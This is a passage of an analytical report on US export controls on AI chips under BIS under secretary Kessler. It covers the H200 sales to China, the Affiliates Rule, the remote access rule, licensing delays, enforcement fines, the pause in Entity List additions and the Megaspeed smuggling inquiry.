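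How much the chips help China depends partly on what it can get elsewhere. Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei's latest chip was still behind the H100, which came out in 2022. If that is right, the H200 gives Chinese companies a better chip than they can buy at home, which supports Pottinger's concern. Buying it also makes them more reliant on Nvidia, which seems to be part of what Kessler meant by the American ecosystem.

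The effects were small at first. According to Legis1, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had shipped, although BIS had approved licences worth about $10 billion. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

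### The Affiliates Rule

Kessler seems to have had more influence over tougher measures in late summer 2025. In August, BIS ended an exemption that had let a few foreign chipmakers send American equipment to their factories in China without a licence. It planned to approve what they needed to run their existing factories, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade them. A month later it issued the Affiliates Rule, which Kessler "championed", according to TTNews.

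Until then, Entity List restrictions applied only to companies BIS had named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying until officials noticed and listed the subsidiary too. Under the new rule, any company at least 50% owned by listed companies automatically came under the same restrictions. Kessler said BIS was "closing the loopholes".

The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners, so it covers a chip trader if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. It also applies down a chain of ownership (Federal Register, 2025). If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a data centre operator, the rule covers the holding company and therefore the operator, even though the listed company's indirect stake in the operator is only 30%. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and a large minority stake was a warning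 sign that required further checks.

Within days, China announced sweeping new limits on exports of rare earth magnets, which manufacturers need for products from cars to weapons, and cited the Affiliates Rule as part of its justification. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned Kessler beforehand that the rule would be hard to implement. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed the account, including the warning, and called it a misrepresentation. The department's spokespeople declined to comment. The reported warning was about implementation, so even if the account is accurate, it does not show that anyone told Kessler to expect retaliation from China.

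The United States suspended the rule as part of a one-year trade truce that Trump and Xi agreed at the end of October 2025. The suspension began on 10 November, about six weeks after the rule took effect. BIS estimated that exporters would file only 245 fewer licence applications over the year as a result. That figure probably understates the rule's importance, because many exporters would have stopped selling to affected companies rather than apply for licences they expected BIS to refuse.

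BIS had set the suspended Affiliates Rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Shortly before that date, it postponed the return to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had also extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, and attributed the move to the latest round of trade talks. The Affiliates Rule was still suspended at the start of December 2026.

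### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also legally use American chips without importing them. In 2009, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because no hardware or software crossed a border, and it confirmed this view in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore rent restricted chips to customers in China, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

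Kessler had promised Warren that he would look at remote access, and in his May 2025 guidance he warned companies about Chinese AI models trained on American chips. The new rule addressed that concern by requiring a licence for data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

The rule came soon after press reports that American intelligence officials had identified an executive close to Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. Wyden and Neal cited those reports in their letter. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

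Unlike the diffusion rule, the new one does not limit a country's total computing power, and it adds licence requirements for only five countries instead of the whole world. A Malaysian company could in theory get licences for more than 50,000 H100s, but BIS could also refuse it a licence for even one. BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls.

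Contract chip manufacturers must presume that advanced chips from designers without approval are restricted AI chips, unless one of several exceptions applies. The new rule also narrows those exceptions for designers in certain countries, making it harder for a company to avoid the controls by having its own AI chips made abroad.

Morrison Foerster point out that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers had been legal. These assertions could matter to operators who relied on BIS's old advice that renting out computing power was not an export.

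Eighteen months after Kessler stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, the rule formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rules on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and an exception that helps manufacturers move chips through their supply chains.

In May 2025 the department said that BIS would issue a replacement for the diffusion rule. According to BIS, the rule that eventually replaced it came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. The press release announcing the new rule does not include a statement from Kessler.

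## Licences, the Entity List and enforcement under Kessler

Kessler seems to have kept unusually tight control over individual licences, though other officials may have written the biggest chip rule of 2026. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, many of them routine, and earlier under secretaries rarely got involved in individual applications. In the April 2026 Bloomberg story republished by TTNews, several unnamed people said Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. They said he now had an IT system that sped up these checks and let him block any application. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved.

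The same people said Lutnick often demanded the final word too. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that some former officials similarly complained about Lutnick's "micromanaging".

The department's spokespeople declined to comment to Bloomberg, but an unnamed person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false. The person said the administration had taken more control of the agency's work, but that this had not caused a backlog. A White House spokesman praised BIS's "hands-on approach" and said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions were over. Neither denied in the story that Kessler could veto licences, so the disagreement is mostly about whether his checks slowed licensing.

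### How much licensing slowed

Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025. A defender of the bureau blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. Together, these could explain the whole drop. If applications fell from 100 to 85 and BIS lost 43 of the year's 365 days, it would process about 75.

But the shutdown began on 1 October 2025, so it cannot explain earlier delays. Senator Warren raised some of these in a letter to Lutnick and Kessler on 29 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025, which ended the day before the shutdown. The bureau processed 30,500 applications that year, 20% fewer than its average for 2019 to 2023. Companies submitted fewer applications, which may account for much of this drop, although some may have applied less because they expected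 a long wait.

The figures for waiting times are harder to compare than they look:

| Average wait | Period | Applications covered |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | Fiscal year 2023 | All |
| 76 days | First half of 2025 | Chip industry exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain |
| 62 days | 2025 | All |

The Semiconductor Industry Association collected the 76-day figure from its members. Bloomberg compared it with the 38-day average, but the two figures cover different sets of licences. According to the bureau's defender, chips going to allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the industry's cases were probably harder than average. Warren's figure of 62 days, which she took from Politico, is a better comparison with the 38-day average, and it still shows a rise of more than 60%.

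Part of the delay predated Kessler, because the licensing pause of early 2025 reportedly lasted for months. At a staff meeting in February 2026, he reportedly drew groans from some of the staff by insisting that there was no pause and that the bureau's statistics showed no change. The bureau's defender said this account was false too.

Warren wrote that BIS was reportedly holding some routine applications indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit. She asked whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself and whether the committees that settle disputes between departments were still meeting regularly. She wanted answers by 12 August. Those committees and the appeals process deal with decisions, so a company whose application is on hold has no refusal to appeal.

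The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China. Trump had already decided to allow those sales, so Kessler may have thought he was carrying out the president's policy. But if the account is right, closer scrutiny does not fully explain how he used his control over licences, since exports to China would normally get the most scrutiny.

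### The loss of experienced staff

BIS was also short of staff. Its headcount had dropped by 101, or 19%, since 2024, according to government personnel figures that Bloomberg cited. The unit that handles licences and writes rules had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 staff, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. An office set up to work with allies on export controls had no staff.

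The bureau's defender said that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they did their jobs. That may be true of some, but BIS still has to replace their knowledge. A licensing officer needs to understand what a particular chip or machine tool can do and who might want it. Nine of the senior officials who left had been at the bureau for a decade or more.

BIS got a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, though most of the new money was for enforcement. The bureau hoped to have 100 more staff by July. That month, Kessler asked Congress for another $11.7 million and 38 positions in the licensing unit for engineers and other technical experts. They would mainly support enforcement by working out whether exports under investigation had needed a licence.

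### Fines and the enforcement budget

In the same testimony, Kessler said that penalties for export violations had been "anemic" before the Trump administration. BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and he said that administrative penalties in 2026 had already reached double the previous year's amount. He singled out three cases:

- Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments of its machines through another country.
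- Cadence, which makes chip design software, paid a $95 million administrative penalty for illegal exports.
- Bosch agreed to $36 million in penalties after microelectronics and car software went to a company on the Entity List.

The increase is real, but 2024 was a low year to compare with. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei, nearly as much as its total for 2025. One large settlement can greatly change a year's total, and the Applied Materials penalty alone is more than 15 times what BIS collected in 2024.

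The two biggest cases also began before Kessler arrived. Cadence received a subpoena from BIS in 2021, and Applied Materials received one from federal prosecutors in 2022. Kessler's bureau deserves credit for finishing the cases and for the size of the penalties. But because such cases take years, the fines from 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of how well BIS was investigating chip smuggling at the time.

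Kessler told the committee that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million, which would pay for 669 positions instead of 299 and 65 officials overseas instead of 25. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The overseas posts matter especially for AI chips, because someone often has to visit a data centre to check whether the servers are still there.

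### The halt in Entity List additions

BIS added 463 entries to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023. According to Warren's letter, it had added none since 9 October 2025. One of her questions refers to four additions in 2026, but she seems to mean four BIS notices in the Federal Register. She also cited a June 2026 Reuters report that the United States had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks.

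It is unclear who stopped the listings. Warren wrote in one place that BIS had reportedly refused to add the companies, and in another that the Trump administration had reportedly blocked BIS from adding them. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes it as Lutnick's decision. Kessler is probably responsible if BIS refused, but he may have had little choice if the order came from above.

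The most likely motive is the trade truce with China. The additions stopped in the month that Trump and Xi agreed to it. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that Lutnick argued with senior White House officials that export restrictions would stoke the trade war. That argument is serious, given how China had just responded to the Affiliates Rule.

The drawback is that the list goes out of date quickly. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS could cover new subsidiaries of listed companies only by naming them one at a time, and it had stopped naming them. Kessler had promised Warren in 2025 that he would never remove a company from the list at Xi's request, but his promise did not cover declining to add one.

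The Times also reported a dispute over a $7 billion deal by Oracle, the American cloud company, to lease chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent. When administration officials approached Oracle about cancelling the deal, Kessler reportedly said that Lutnick, his boss, objected because it would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Kessler's own view is unknown. Neither Commerce nor Nvidia immediately responded to Rogelberg's request for comment.

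### Megaspeed

The case that became most damaging to Kessler personally involved Megaspeed, the data centre company behind Bessent's complaint about who "has the pen". Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years, according to a report by The Information cited by Rogelberg. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

The main events differ a good deal in how well they are established:

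| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Official statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview its chief executive | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails investigators, citing Kessler's permission | Unnamed officials |
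| Later in 2025 | Commerce halts its work and the Justice Department takes over | Official statement for the handover; unnamed officials for the timing and reasons |
| 13 November 2026 | Bessent says that other departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months | Television interview |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the list | Public action |
| 3 December 2026 | CBS reports that chip smuggling cases stalled inside Commerce | Unnamed insiders |

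The Department of Justice (2026) released the official version on 16 November in a joint statement with Commerce. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not specify which reports were wrong. They did not mention the email or Kessler.

#### The email and the handover

The New York Times had reported on the email a week earlier, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). In the email, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, asked for information about the inquiry and said Kessler had given the company permission to get in touch. Companies often talk to agents about cases that involve them, but these agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their boss. Some of them thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case.

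Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a more favourable account from an unnamed Commerce official. In this account, the staff declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce officials also denied that senior officials had interfered or had told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* by the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026).

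These accounts are compatible, because Kessler could have told Nvidia that it was free to contact the investigators without telling the investigators to help. His reported instruction is good evidence that he did not want special treatment for Nvidia once his staff had raised the matter, but it does not show what he had discussed with the company beforehand. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed two months earlier, so it had more reason to find out how much trouble it was in than to protect a customer.

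People familiar with the incident told the Times that the case moved quickly to the Justice Department to avoid any risk of compromising it. Public Trust Tracker's summary adds that the Justice Department asked for the transfer. The joint statement puts the handover after the June inspection but gives no date or reason. Commerce cannot prosecute crimes, so a serious smuggling case would probably have ended up with the Justice Department anyway.

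Others were asking questions about Megaspeed around the same time. According to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. It asked Washington for help that September and later complained of getting "limited information or assistance". In October, Senator Cotton's office sent a letter urging Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, including its ties to American chip companies. By then, Commerce had been investigating for at least nine months.

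#### Why the listing took so long

BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List while a criminal inquiry was under way. To list a company, the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, which is a much lower standard than proof of a crime. Agencies sometimes wait so as not to alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the inspection in June 2025.

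BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after that inspection and 10 days after Bessent's complaint. Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026) reports that BIS listed six others at the same time. Asked about Lutnick's part in the delay, Trump said, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker. By November 2026 Nvidia had already stopped selling directly to Megaspeed, so the listing had little effect on those sales, but it made it harder for Megaspeed to buy from other suppliers.

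Nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed by 1 December. American officials reportedly suspect its chief executive at the time of the inspection of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The executive left the company in August 2025. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

#### Congress and the other smuggling cases

Members of both parties opened inquiries in November. On the 4th, the Republican chairs of three House committees, including Mast, asked Nvidia's chief executive to attend a closed briefing. On the 12th, Wyden and Neal began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats also want to know whether the company's contacts with Commerce officials affected the Megaspeed case, as Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US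 Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, but the date has since moved to 17 December.

The CBS report of 3 December widened the accusation beyond one company. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes CBS as saying that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce." Investigators reportedly became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

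Commerce had said in November that it was "aggressively enforcing its rules". In their joint statement, the two departments pointed to 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under Trump. Those charges make a complete halt unlikely. But the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, brings such charges, so some cases could still have made progress only after they left Kessler's bureau.
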